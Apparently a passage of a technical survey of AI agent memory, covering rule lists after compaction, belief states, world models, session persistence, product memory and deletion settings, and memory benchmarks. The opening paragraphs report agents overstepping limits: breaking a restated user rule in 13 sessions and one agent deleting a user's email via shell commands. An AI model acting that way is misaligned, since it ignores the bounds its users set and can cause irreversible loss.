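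Wang and colleagues automate that step with a separate store. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether the message contains an instruction that should outlast the current request. If so, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the harness places after every summary. The list captured 90–95% of the rules in the three settings, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. The list's weakest category was limits on actions, at 88%, where a miss is likely to do the most harm. The model never removes anything from the list, so a ban stays there after the user lifts it. It also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule the agent found in a project's documentation.

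All of these methods show the model the rule, but the model can still break it, as the 13 sessions with a restated rule showed. The alternative is to enforce permissions outside the model, for example with a harness that refuses to run a delete command until the user approves it. None of these studies compared such a system with the other remedies. The closest evidence is that Ying and colleagues recorded no violations when the forbidden action was unavailable, but their definition counts only actions that take effect, so this result was almost guaranteed. It doesn't show how well real permission systems block the different ways an agent could achieve the same result.

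Yue's agent, for instance, deleted email by running commands on her computer, so a check on a single "delete" tool might not have stopped it. Read-only access to the mail account would have stopped it and still let the agent suggest what to delete. Permissions work for rules about sending, spending or deleting, which software can check. They are little help with an instruction such as "use primary sources", which has to stay in the model's context to have any effect.

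## Agents that keep a model of the environment instead of a transcript

An agent can avoid a growing transcript by keeping a description of the environment's current state and revising it after every step. In the repair example, the description would record only that line 42 has `<=` and that nobody has run the tests since the edit.

Designs of this kind share one rule:

new state = update(old state, last action, new observation)

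The agent chooses its next action from the new state, so the harness no longer has to show it the earlier steps. The update runs at every step, unlike occasional compaction, and can overwrite a fact as soon as it stops being true. The belief update in the section on why an agent needs a history is the exact version of this rule, which most working agents only approximate.

### Writing down what the history implies

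An agent may have every fact it needs in its transcript and still not work out what those facts imply. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (Potapov, 2026) tests this with small mazes described only in text. The agent has to find a key, a treasure chest and the exit. After each move it receives a one-line report, for example that a wall blocked its way. Some squares are rivers that carry the agent downstream in an unknown direction, and others are pits that move it elsewhere.

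On mazes of five by four squares, with a limit of 200 steps, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 30% of runs when it read the full history before moving, and in 60% when it also wrote a note on its position and plans first. Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate rose from 40% to 70% with notes. These figures come from only a few runs. The notes added no new facts, so the gain came from reasoning before moving, but the experiment can't show whether recording the state helped beyond the extra reasoning. Four smaller models solved 0–3% of these mazes without notes and none with them. A written state probably helps only a model that can work the state out correctly.

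### A belief that the model writes

In Potapov's test the notes supplemented the history. *PABU* removes the history and has the model act from a short text with five parts:

- the user's request, which never changes
- the current stage of the task, such as finding an object
- the actions the agent has already tried in this stage
- the actions now available
- earlier observations that the model chose to save

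The agent also sees the latest observation. In a single call at each step, the model decides whether to save that observation, names the current stage, and then chooses an action. If the stage hasn't changed, the harness adds the last action to the list of attempts, which discourages the agent from repeating it. This text is called a belief state in the method, but it contains no probabilities. At the start of each task, the text contains only the request.

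The researchers trained the model on successful runs that another language model had labelled with the stages, the essential actions and the observations that later steps would need. Where a recorded action achieved nothing, they replaced it with the next one that did. A version with 8 billion parameters completed 81.0% of tasks across eight text environments, compared with 65.4% for the next best system trained on the same runs. It did worse than that system on questions about weather (35% against 60%) and films (75% against 90%).

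Most of the improvement seems to come from the training rather than the belief. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks.

| Actions used in training | What the model reads | Tasks completed | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, as recorded | Full history | 48.5% | 1,672,000 | 22,000 |
| Only those that advance the task | Full history | 80.5% | 1,389,000 | 18,000 |
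| All, with unhelpful ones replaced | Full history | 84.5% | 1,016,000 | 15,000 |
| All, with unhelpful ones replaced | Written belief | 90.0% | 502,000 | 26,000 |

Training on better actions added 36 percentage points. Replacing the history with a belief added another 5.5 points and halved the input, but increased the output.

This design fails when the model doesn't save an observation it needs later, because the observation is gone after the next step. It also fails when the model wrongly judges a stage complete and moves on too early. When the researchers removed parts of the belief, performance in the household game depended mainly on the record of actions, while performance in a crafting game depended more on earlier observations. The model learned from successful runs, so it may handle rare failures badly.

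One clear advantage of the design is that a side constraint in the original request, such as a ban, stays in view for the whole task because it can't be lost in a summary. But the belief has no separate place for a message that the user sends halfway through, so a later "don't touch the test files" would be kept only if the model saved it as an observation.

A more structured version stores the belief as a knowledge graph, a set of short statements that each link two things or give a property of one. *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) adds new statements after each step and deletes outdated ones. In the repair example, "line 42 uses `<`" would disappear when the agent edits the line. The agent retrieves only the statements relevant to its task, so it can still miss one that it has stored correctly.

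### Probabilities from a separate program

*Belief-State Engine* uses a program of under 400 lines, instead of the language model, to update beliefs about the environment. The program applies Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Each step is a fresh model call that includes a list of possible states with their probabilities, but none of the history. Two histories that lead to the same probabilities therefore produce the same input, whereas their transcripts could differ.

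Someone has to supply the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. In the server example, these include the 80% accuracy of the status check and the 90% success rate of a restart. If an observation has zero probability under these numbers, the program alerts an operator, which exposes one kind of error. Each new run resets the belief to the starting probabilities.

Mistakes in the program itself are harder to notice. The first published version left out the prediction step, so it did not account for the effects of the agent's own actions, much like the agent that forgot its restart. The current version corrects this.

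The main test was Tiger, a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and gives the right answer 85% of the time. After one reading, opening the door that seems safe yields an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. Two matching readings raise the chance of choosing the safe door to 97% and the average to about +6.7.

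GPT-4o played 40 games in each of three arrangements. With only the latest reading, it opened a door at once every time and succeeded in 32 games (80%). It did the same when it kept its own belief in words. With the calculated probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 games (95%). A repeat with the same settings produced 21 successes in 25 games (84%), so the true advantage may be smaller than 15 percentage points.

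On a larger task, the agent attacked a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or protected, which gives 64 possible states. The agent that used calculated probabilities scored an average of −2.8 points and the one that kept its belief in words scored 7.9, but the uncertainty was too large to rank them. The machines' states also never changed, so the simulation didn't test whether the program could keep up with a changing environment. The researchers had planned to include an agent that reads its full history, but their budget didn't cover it, so the experiment doesn't show that the filter beats an ordinary transcript. The experiment also used GPT-4o, which is an old model.

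### A state made of numbers

Neither a list of facts nor a table of probabilities works well when the observations are raw images and nobody can list the possible states. Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed, learns its own representation instead. Its state has two parts, a vector h that carries information from step to step and a vector z that describes the present moment:

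hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The first equation uses the previous state and action to predict the current state. The second uses the new image x to correct that prediction. The "~" means that the agent draws z at random from the probabilities q. The agent predicts and then corrects, as in Bayes' rule, but f and q are neural networks that it learns from experience. A third network predicts z from h alone, so the agent can imagine what would follow from a series of actions without taking them. Dreamer learns its policy mostly from such imagined runs.

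Because h has a fixed size, step 10,000 takes the same amount of computation as step 10. The agent normally resets h to a fixed starting value at the beginning of each episode (one attempt at a task). The reset doesn't change the network weights, so the agent keeps what it learned about how doors work in general but loses the record of which door it opened in the last attempt.

The vector h may not contain everything the agent needs. Training strengthens whatever helped predict images and rewards over fairly short stretches of experience (64 steps in the third version of Dreamer), so h may never store a clue that matters only thousands of steps later, as in the T-shaped maze. Errors also build up in imagined runs, where no new image corrects them. People can't read h directly, but Dreamer's decoder turns the state back into an image, which gives some idea of what the agent expects to see.

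### A robot's map

Many robots keep an explicit map instead. A common type divides the floor into small squares and stores the probability that each one is blocked. Each sensor reading updates the odds for a square:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | blocked) / P(reading | free)

If a sensor is right 80% of the time, each "blocked" reading makes the odds that a spot is occupied four times as high. Ten such readings of a chair raise the odds from even to more than a million to one. If someone then moves the chair, the robot needs ten "free" readings to get back to even odds, because this calculation assumes that objects never move. Mapping software can reduce this delay by capping the probability. With a cap of 97%, three "free" readings bring the probability below 50%.

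A map often outlasts the run, unlike Dreamer's state. A robot vacuum cleaner can save its floor plan, load it the next day and then work out where it is on the plan. If it gets that position wrong, it may record new obstacles in the wrong places and damage a correct map.

Agents built on vision-language models often have no such map. Potapov notes that they can retrieve stored pictures of a place they have visited, but the pictures don't give them a route back.

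### Generated worlds that drift

Developers also use "world model" for systems that generate an environment as a person or an agent moves through it. The model produces each video frame from the earlier frames and the latest action. The simplest designs don't store the position of a tree that has left the screen, so if the tree comes back into view, the model has to reconstruct it from earlier frames or generate a new one.

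Early systems often invented whatever was out of view. Willison (2024) reports in *Genie 2* that in Oasis, a 2024 imitation of the game Minecraft, looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to replace the surroundings with a new world. Google DeepMind's Genie 2 could remember some places that were out of view.

Its successor, Genie 3, does better. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and its visual memory reaches back as far as one minute, or 1,440 frames at 24 frames per second. Genie 3 has no explicit three-dimensional model of the scene, and its developers say the consistency emerged without one. In a conference talk reported by TechSpot, Google gave lower figures of a few seconds of consistency for the first release and around a minute for a later version.

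Google announced Genie 4 on 28 October 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). It adds sound and more realistic movement, but not longer sessions. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction, so the memory of a place can't reach back further than that. Google DeepMind also warns that details can drift and objects can fail to persist, especially as a session goes on, after several complicated changes to the prompt, or when the user moves around the scene.

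Google tests its agent SIMA in these worlds and hopes to train other agents there. If a door moves while an agent looks away, the agent's memory of the door will be wrong even though it was correct when formed. Long training in such a world could teach an agent to trust its memory less than it should in a real building.

### Putting a language model in charge of the state

An explicit record avoids that kind of drift if it is updated correctly. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to imitate environments such as a computer terminal. If an agent deletes `report.txt`, a terminal may print nothing, so the deletion is easy to miss in a transcript of outputs. A later attempt to read the file must still fail.

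Their model generates both the text to display and proposed changes to a stored state. The harness applies the changes to a copy, checks them against known rules, and saves them only if they pass. General knowledge of how the terminal behaves stays fixed across runs, while each run has its own record of which files exist. If the record doesn't mention a file, the model has to treat the file's existence as unknown rather than assume it is absent.

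*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can keep a model of an environment up to date. In the maintenance part, the language model receives a story in instalments and uses tools to update a simulated world to match. In one example, a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. The simulation checks that each change has a valid form, but the language model has to supply any step the story leaves out, such as the courier handing the card to the guard.

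The first score, completion, is the share of required events, objects and prohibitions that the model handled correctly. The second, relations, is the share of requirements about cause, order and timing that it met. A gate that opens before the card arrives can count as a completed event but fail on relations. Later changes can't repair an earlier mistake. A language model judges whether events took place, and programs check the relations between them.

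In the prediction part, the model forecasts how a world will change, and a program compares its answer with the simulation. The score is F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses changes or predicts ones that don't happen. A prediction counts only if both the property and its new value are correct.

| Model | Completion | Relations | Prediction without feedback | Prediction with feedback | Prediction 48 time units ahead |
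|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 0.813 | 0.738 | 0.410 | 0.589 | 0.169 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.752 | 0.574 | 0.392 | 0.494 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.744 | 0.580 | 0.395 | 0.522 | 0.159 |
| Qwen-3.8 Flash | 0.735 | 0.627 | 0.315 | 0.414 | 0.145 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.734 | 0.543 | 0.182 | 0.352 | 0.156 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.709 | 0.546 | 0.377 | 0.543 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.238 | 0.547 | 0.225 |
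| GLM 5.3 | 0.692 | 0.516 | 0.174 | 0.276 | 0.087 |

Every model did worse on relations than on completion. The models met an average of 68% of the causal requirements on the easiest version, which supplied all the objects and abilities, and 36% on the hardest, where they started with only a map and had to build everything else. Scores also fell from one instalment to the next. Running DeepSeek in a different harness changed its maintenance scores by less than 0.01, so the weakness seems to lie in the model.

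These were mostly smaller or cheaper models, and the maintenance scores come from nine cases that Chen and colleagues selected because they separated the first three models well. The strongest current models might do considerably better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a state is correct because it is explicit, since a model can neatly record a gate as open when it should still be shut.

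### Accuracy, cost and inspection

| Form | Typical error | Main cost | Normally reset? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written belief | Model drops or misjudges a fact | Extra output at each step | Yes, at each task | Yes |
| Bayesian filter | Wrong probabilities or a missing state | Someone has to model the environment | Yes, to starting probabilities | Yes |
| Recurrent state | Old information fades, imagined runs drift | Training | Yes, at each episode | Only indirectly |
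| Robot map | Moved objects, wrong position | Storage grows with the area | Often not | Yes |
| Generated world | Places change out of view | Computing every frame | Yes, with each new world | Only the images |
| Explicit state kept by a model | Changes missing or in the wrong order | Many tool calls | Yes, at each run | Yes, field by field |

The filter is the most accurate when its numbers are right, but few environments come with them. For the other forms, checking the environment again may matter more than the format. In *World Agent*, when the models had only general descriptions of the rules, their prediction scores fell from 0.27 to 0.04 over a run without feedback, but only from 0.43 to 0.39 when they learned the true changes after each action. An agent that reopens a file before editing it gets the same kind of correction.

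A short state doesn't always save money. *PABU* replaces the full history with a written belief, which cut input from 1,016,000 tokens to 502,000. But the belief's text changes at every step, so a provider can reuse little of the earlier computation. If caching covered 80% of the full-history input and cut the price of that part to a fifth, the full history would cost as much as about 366,000 uncached tokens, less than the written belief. These tasks took only about eight steps, and over hundreds of steps the written belief would probably be cheaper.

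It is easier to see why an agent acted from a written belief or a table of probabilities than from a long transcript, because the belief or table is short and contains nearly everything specific to the task that the model had when it chose. A person can also correct a false entry before the next step, which is practically impossible with a recurrent vector. But you need a log to find out where an entry came from, as with the 94% in the server example.

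## What survives the end of a session

A new session starts without the contents of the previous one unless something has copied them elsewhere. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, begins with a fresh context window.

If the user from the repair example returns the next morning and the agent has carried nothing over, it can see `<=` in line 42 of `auth/tokens.py`, but it can't tell that it made the edit, that nobody has run the tests since, or that it must not change the test files. But a complete reset also removes failed attempts that might lead the model into further mistakes, and it prevents a false note from one session from affecting the next.

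Agents can carry information over in a saved transcript, a checkpoint of the running program, notes in files, a searchable store, or the model's weights. Many products combine several of these.

### Resuming a transcript

The simplest method is to save the whole history and reload it when the user resumes the session. The harness records each message, tool call and result as it occurs, so nobody has to decide what is worth keeping. The model then reads the same text it would have if the session had never stopped, or a compacted version if the text no longer fits in the context window.

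Some providers now manage persistence across sessions for developers. On 10 September 2026, OpenAI announced the public beta of an Agents API in *Cathetan rilis*, the Javanese edition of its release notes. The API's "durable sessions" let an agent continue earlier work, while OpenAI handles compaction and recovery.

A transcript contains nothing about what happened while the session was closed. If a colleague edited a file overnight, the resumed agent has to reopen it to find out.

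An agent can also search old transcripts without resuming them. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, paying users of the Claude app can ask about an earlier conversation, and Claude searches for it with a tool call that appears in the current chat. Searching uses less of the context window than loading a full transcript, but it works only if the search finds the right passage.

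### Restarting the program

A checkpoint saves the state of the running program, such as which step of a plan it has reached and which results it is waiting for. The program can then continue from the middle of a task.

Ke (2026), in *Quine*, describes a system that leaves much of this work to the operating system. Quine runs each agent as a process (an ordinary running program) under POSIX, the standard that Unix-like operating systems follow. The agent's state is in three places, which differ in how long they last:

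| Location | Typical contents | After a restart with `exec` | After the program exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process memory | Context window, intermediate results | Lost | Lost |
| Environment variables | Short progress notes, settings | Kept | Lost |
| Files | Long records, finished work | Kept | Kept |

Environment variables are short named values that a program receives when it starts. A helper agent gets its own copy of them, so it can read the progress notes its parent stored there but can't change the originals.

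When its context is nearly full, a Quine agent writes its progress to an environment variable or a file, then starts a fresh copy of itself with `exec`, a system call that replaces the program inside a process without ending the process. The new copy has an empty context but keeps the same process number, task description and open input, so it can continue reading where the old one stopped. Because the task description doesn't change, any ban in it survives every restart. Once the program exits, the environment variables are lost and only files remain.

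Ke tested this by asking agents to find a particular passage in conversations of 4,000 to 279,000 tokens. On a 178,000-token conversation, the agent restarted itself nine times. Loading the full text at once failed on five of eight samples, while the restarting agent succeeded on all eight. Ke presents these runs as a demonstration that the design works, not as a benchmark.

Ke also points out that ordinary rollback to an earlier state doesn't separate what the agent has learned from what it has changed. After a failed repair, a user may want to undo the edits but keep the agent's knowledge of why they failed. Restoring a checkpoint can't unsend an email either, so an agent that restarts from before the email may send it again.

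### Notes in files

Claude Code reads two kinds of file at the start of a session. People write `CLAUDE.md`, which contains instructions for the project. The model writes its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory. These notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, decisions about the project, and where to find outside information, such as in an issue tracker.

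The model decides during the session whether something will be useful later. Anthropic tells it not to save anything it can work out from the code, including file paths and debugging fixes. In the repair example, it would leave out the change to line 42 but might save the ban on editing test files as a correction.

Each note has its own file, and an index called `MEMORY.md` lists them. At the start of a session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The model opens individual notes when it needs them. If the index grows beyond the limit, the harness returns an error with an instruction to shorten it, because later sessions won't load the rest. The harness also records when the model last changed a note, which helps the model and the user judge whether the note is still current.

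OpenAI's *Memories* explains that Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for some time, then extracts useful information in the background, removes passwords and other secrets, and merges the results into files on the user's computer. Users can exclude conversations that involved web searches or other outside sources, which helps keep website text out of later sessions. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes an optional feature that also creates memories from what is on the user's screen.

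*Codex CLI Memory Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the merging step takes into account how often Codex has used each memory, so unused ones gradually disappear. This suits facts such as which package manager a project uses, but it may work badly for rules that rarely apply. An agent might go months without needing a ban on touching the production database, but the ban is still essential when it applies.

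### One cycle of a searchable store

An agent can't read an index of many thousands of notes, so it needs a way to search larger memories. Du describes stores in which each entry has a timestamp, an importance score and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that software uses to find similar entries. The example below applies such a store to the repair task, with invented entries and scores.

After the session, a model reads the transcript and decides what to write. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) distinguishes storing a run as it happened, storing a lesson from it, and deriving a general rule from many similar runs. Here the model writes three short entries: the expiry check now uses `<=`, the project uses `pytest`, and the user does not want the test files changed. The model has to guess whether the user meant the last one for only this task or for all future ones.

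The software then organises the store. The store already has an entry about `pytest`, so the software merges the new entry into it and updates the date. It also marks an older entry, which has the expiry check using `<`, as outdated. It can also combine several events into a general fact. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format three times, and the software records that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. Du considers this the weakest step in most systems, because it depends on hand-written rules or on periodic summaries that are hard to check.

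Thirty days later, the user writes that the login test is failing again, and the software has to choose which entries to load. Luo and colleagues describe retrieval that takes similarity, importance and age into account. A simple formula of this kind is:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.3 × importance + 0.2 × 0.5^(age in days / 30)

Similarity and importance range from 0 to 1, and the last term halves every 30 days.

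| Entry | Similarity | Importance | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry check now uses `<=` | 0.8 | 0.5 | 30 days | 0.65 |
| User does not want test files changed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 30 days | 0.57 |
| Login page has a new logo | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 day | 0.53 |
| Project uses `pytest` | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30 days | 0.47 |

If the harness loads the top two entries, the agent learns about the ban. Ranked by similarity alone, the ban would come last. Age can also push it out of the top two. If the user returns after 90 days instead, the ban's score drops to 0.50, below that of a day-old note about the logo, although the user may still expect the agent to obey the ban. A ranked store is therefore a poor place for rules that always apply. OpenAI likewise advises Codex users to put required guidance in the instruction file `AGENTS.md` or the project's documentation, and not to rely on memories for it.

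The wording of the search matters as well. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The agent needs the crash log from two sessions earlier, but the most similar text in the store may be something else. Some systems have a model rewrite the question before searching. The size of the entries is also a trade-off, since single tool calls are easy to match but lack context, while whole sessions make the relevant part hard to find.

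### FlowState: letting the agent open old records as it works

An agent often discovers only partway through a task which old information it needs, so a single search at the start may miss it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlowState*, address this by dividing memory into three parts:

- The repository holds the user's earlier requests, the full text of each entry, the links between entries, and any raw tool results that an entry refers to. It stays outside the context window.
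- The index gives an identifier and a short summary for each entry from earlier requests. The model reads it at every step.
- The active state contains the full text of entries from the current request, plus any old entries the model has opened.

In each call, the model can update the active state, request to open old entries, and either act or reply. An opened entry appears only in the next call, so the model can postpone an action that depends on it. User preferences and constraints are one type of entry, and the agent's own judgements are another, so a side constraint has its own place in the store, which it lacks in *PABU*'s written belief.

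The paper illustrates this with a hotel booking. A user books hotel A for $200 and plans to reconsider if hotel B becomes cheaper. Later, after the agent has dealt with other travel arrangements, B's price falls to $160. The index shows the earlier decision, so the model opens it and finds a link to A's cancellation terms. It opens the terms, which list an $80 cancellation fee. Switching would cost $240 in total, so the model records a new decision to keep A.

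The model can't edit or delete entries from earlier requests. It has to write a new entry and link it to the old one, for example as a replacement. This preserves a history of how a decision changed, but the index keeps growing, and a real service would need another way to handle a user's deletion request.

The index mainly reduces token use. On 150 shopping tasks, Li and colleagues compared FlowState with a version that kept the full text of all old entries in view. That version used 115 million tokens, while FlowState used 45 million. It also completed five tasks to FlowState's eight, but that gap could be due to chance.

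### Training on past runs

Developers can also carry information from past runs into later sessions by training the model on those runs, as *AutoCompact* does with corrected runs. Later sessions don't need to load anything, because training changes the weights, which the model uses in every call. The effect lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

Weights are the hardest of these carriers to inspect or correct. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, find that external stores are best for tracking where an item came from and proving its deletion, and that memory inside a model is worst. A fact has no single location in the weights, so removing it may require further editing or retraining.

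Ordinary conversations can end up in training data. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. By default, it doesn't train on content from business accounts.

| Carrier | When it is saved | Who chooses the contents | What the next session loads | How long it lasts | Can a person read and edit it? |
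|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Nobody | General instructions and the new request | Not at all | Nothing to read |
| Transcript | At every event | Harness saves nearly everything | Full or compacted history | Until deletion or expiry | Mostly readable, harder to edit |
| Checkpoint | At set points, or when the context fills up | Harness, or the agent in Quine | Saved program state | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Depends on the format |
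| Notes in files | During or after a session | Model or user | An index or whole files | Until someone edits or deletes them | Yes |
| Searchable store | During or after a session | Model, fixed rules or both | Highest-scoring entries | Until deletion or expiry | The text, but not the embeddings |
| Weights | During training | Developer | The whole model | Until retraining or replacement | No |

### What current products remember and delete

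The table summarises the makers' documentation. The Claude and Claude Code entries date from November 2026, ChatGPT from October, Gemini mostly from August and Codex from May, so the Codex default may have changed since then.

| Product | Default | What the user can see | How to remove information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings vary by plan and region | A partial summary, saved memories and some sources | Delete the memory, the original chat and any other source |
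| Claude app | On for personal accounts | Every remembered topic | Delete the topic, since deleting the chat is not enough |
| Gemini | Saves adults' chats | Chats and saved facts | Delete the chat, though copies that people reviewed remain |
| Claude Code | On for sessions on the user's computer | All notes, as plain text files | Delete or edit the files |
| Codex | Off | Memory files on the user's computer | Edit the files, though OpenAI advises against relying on this |

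The Claude app saves topics to memory while the user chats. This memory also extends to Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, when it runs in the cloud. By default, the app leaves out sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics. It never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even if the user asks it to. In most organisations created since 31 October 2026, memory is initially on for each member, while members of older organisations have to turn it on.

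ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from old chats. Google saves adults' Gemini activity by default, and it also turned on the use of past chats by default when it extended that feature to Canada.

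Users can't always see everything that influences a reply. Claude lists all its remembered topics and lets the user edit them. ChatGPT's summary leaves out some of what the system can use, and the list of sources under a reply may also be incomplete. Gemini labels replies that use facts the user asked it to save, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

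Deleting a fact is complicated because it may be stored in several places. If a user tells ChatGPT about an illness and it saves a memory, deleting the chat may not delete the memory, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. The option "Don't mention this again" deletes neither. OpenAI may also keep a log of a deleted memory for up to 30 days. Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats, so ChatGPT can create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

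Anthropic has changed when Claude's memories are deleted. In the older version of memory, which a few organisations still use, deleting a chat also removes its contents from the memory summary. The current version stores memory as separate topics, which remain after the chat is deleted. Until at least August 2026, according to Anthropic's help page at the time, turning memory off for a whole organisation permanently deleted everyone's entries. Now the entries remain, but members can't view or delete them while memory is off. Individual users can still pause memory, which keeps their entries, or reset it, which deletes them all.

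Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses a different period. But according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, chats that human reviewers have read remain for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

All three assistants offer temporary chats, which don't add to memory. Google keeps them for 72 hours, and Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting it.

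## What memory across sessions improves, and how it goes wrong

Storing a fact doesn't guarantee that it will help. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the path from a stored fact to a better result into four steps: preservation, access, utilization and effect. An agent's correct recall of a fact shows only that the store preserved it and the agent could access it. To measure the effect, the paper proposes running the same agent on the same tasks with its accumulated memory and again after a reset.

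### A month of simulated work

*SCLATE*, a 2026 Apple paper by Jung, Salekin and colleagues, provides the best current evidence that persistent memory helps. It tested ten models in MetaClaw, a simulation of 30 workdays with 346 graded rounds. Agents that remember the working rules from earlier sessions have an advantage in later ones. The harness stopped and restarted the agent between sessions, and a simulated clock skipped the idle time, so a typical run took about six hours.

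In the baseline runs, the researchers turned off the harness's built-in memory but still let the agent search transcripts of earlier sessions. The other runs used the built-in memory, either alone or with an added memory system. The table gives the percentage of rounds passed, averaged over the ten models.

| Memory | Claude Code | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 50.2 |
| Built-in | 60.6 | 64.6 |
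| Built-in plus Mem0 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Built-in plus Hindsight | 66.0 | 64.2 |
| Built-in plus GBrain | 66.8 | Not tested |

Memory improved the result in all 70 comparisons with the baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, for example, passed 48.6% of rounds without memory, 60.4% with the built-in memory and 74.0% with Hindsight. The benefit of adding a separate system is less certain, because it lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons with built-in memory alone. Each setting had only one run, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

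An agent can partly make up for missing memory by searching old transcripts. Gemini 3.7 Flash used 7.6% of its tool calls for such searches, while no other model used more than 1.6%. Gemini 3.7 Flash also had the highest scores without memory.

Spending more on memory doesn't reliably make an agent more helpful. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) found no link between the two in a test of 500 sessions. OpenClaw, which uses the same model to maintain the memory and do the task, had a success rate that varied by 21 percentage points between models, compared with 6 or 7 points for two systems that kept the memory software fixed.

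### Knowing a preference and acting on it

*Momento* (2026) notes that most memory benchmarks test recall of facts from long conversations. Cherif (2026), in *AgentMemBench*, compared five storage methods on this kind of recall, using a small 7-billion-parameter model. On the longest conversations, embedding search found the right passage for 57% of questions, and the other four methods for at most 0.5%. Finding the passage often wasn't enough to produce a good answer. Across the study's three datasets, embedding search found the right passage 79% of the time, but the model's answers scored only 0.16 out of 1 for overlap with the reference answers. That measure also penalises correct answers that are longer than the reference.

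In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested whether agents could recall information about a user and whether they acted on it. They wrote conversations for 50 invented users, with 1,000 preferences in total, and gave the conversations to 16 systems. For a user with a pollen allergy, the "Know" question is "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" prompt requests a picnic location and a packing list without mentioning the allergy. The agent passes if a judge model rates its reply as taking the allergy into account better than the same model's reply without memory.

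The main measure is the utilization rate:

utilization rate = preferences that pass both tests / preferences that pass the Know test

Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the full conversations, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it knew, the highest rate. GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16.3% when it read the full conversations, but on 54.6% when it used Mem0, which extracts short facts. A memory system can therefore help a weak model use information that was already in its context.

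The systems were worst at acting on preferences related to health and therapy, where a mistake may matter most. Recall also depended on how the user revealed a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 99.3% of the preferences users stated outright, but 49.0% of those that came up in passing, such as in an email the user wanted polished.

Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 knew a preference but didn't act on it. Giving the agent the original conversation passage fixed 31% of them, so the search had failed in those cases. Stating the preference in a plain sentence fixed another 53%, which suggests that the model had not picked it out of the passage. In the remaining 16%, the agent didn't follow the preference even when it was stated plainly. The test used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and newer ones may do better. But the test was also easier than real use, because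 each preference appeared in a single passage.

### Memory systems against a plain search

A memory system usually rewrites conversations into facts, summaries or links before anyone knows what the agent will need. The alternative is to keep the raw text and search it when a question arises. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven memory systems with such a search, on three benchmarks and with three models. Most of the memory systems could retrieve at least as large a share of their stores as the search did.

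The memory systems beat a single search in only 22 of 99 comparisons, and a two-round search in 9. They were still much better than no access to the history. On LongMemEval, a test of recall from long chat histories, Qwen3.6-27B answered 9% of questions correctly without the history, 59–79% with a memory system, 78% with a single search and 81% with a two-round search.

Some of the loss occurs when the software writes the memory. He et al. traced individual facts through a system called PlugMem and found that it fully preserved about 80% of them and had no entry for 4%. Rewriting can also make a preserved fact harder to find by splitting it between entries or replacing the words that would have matched the question.

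Rewriting past runs was more useful for some kinds of task than others. In web tasks, workflows extracted from past runs sometimes helped more than the runs themselves. In tool-calling tasks, several memory methods did worse than a search for similar past runs.

### When memory is worse than none

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents learn from experience in six domains. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that learns these conventions early needs fewer queries later. The researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated:

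gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

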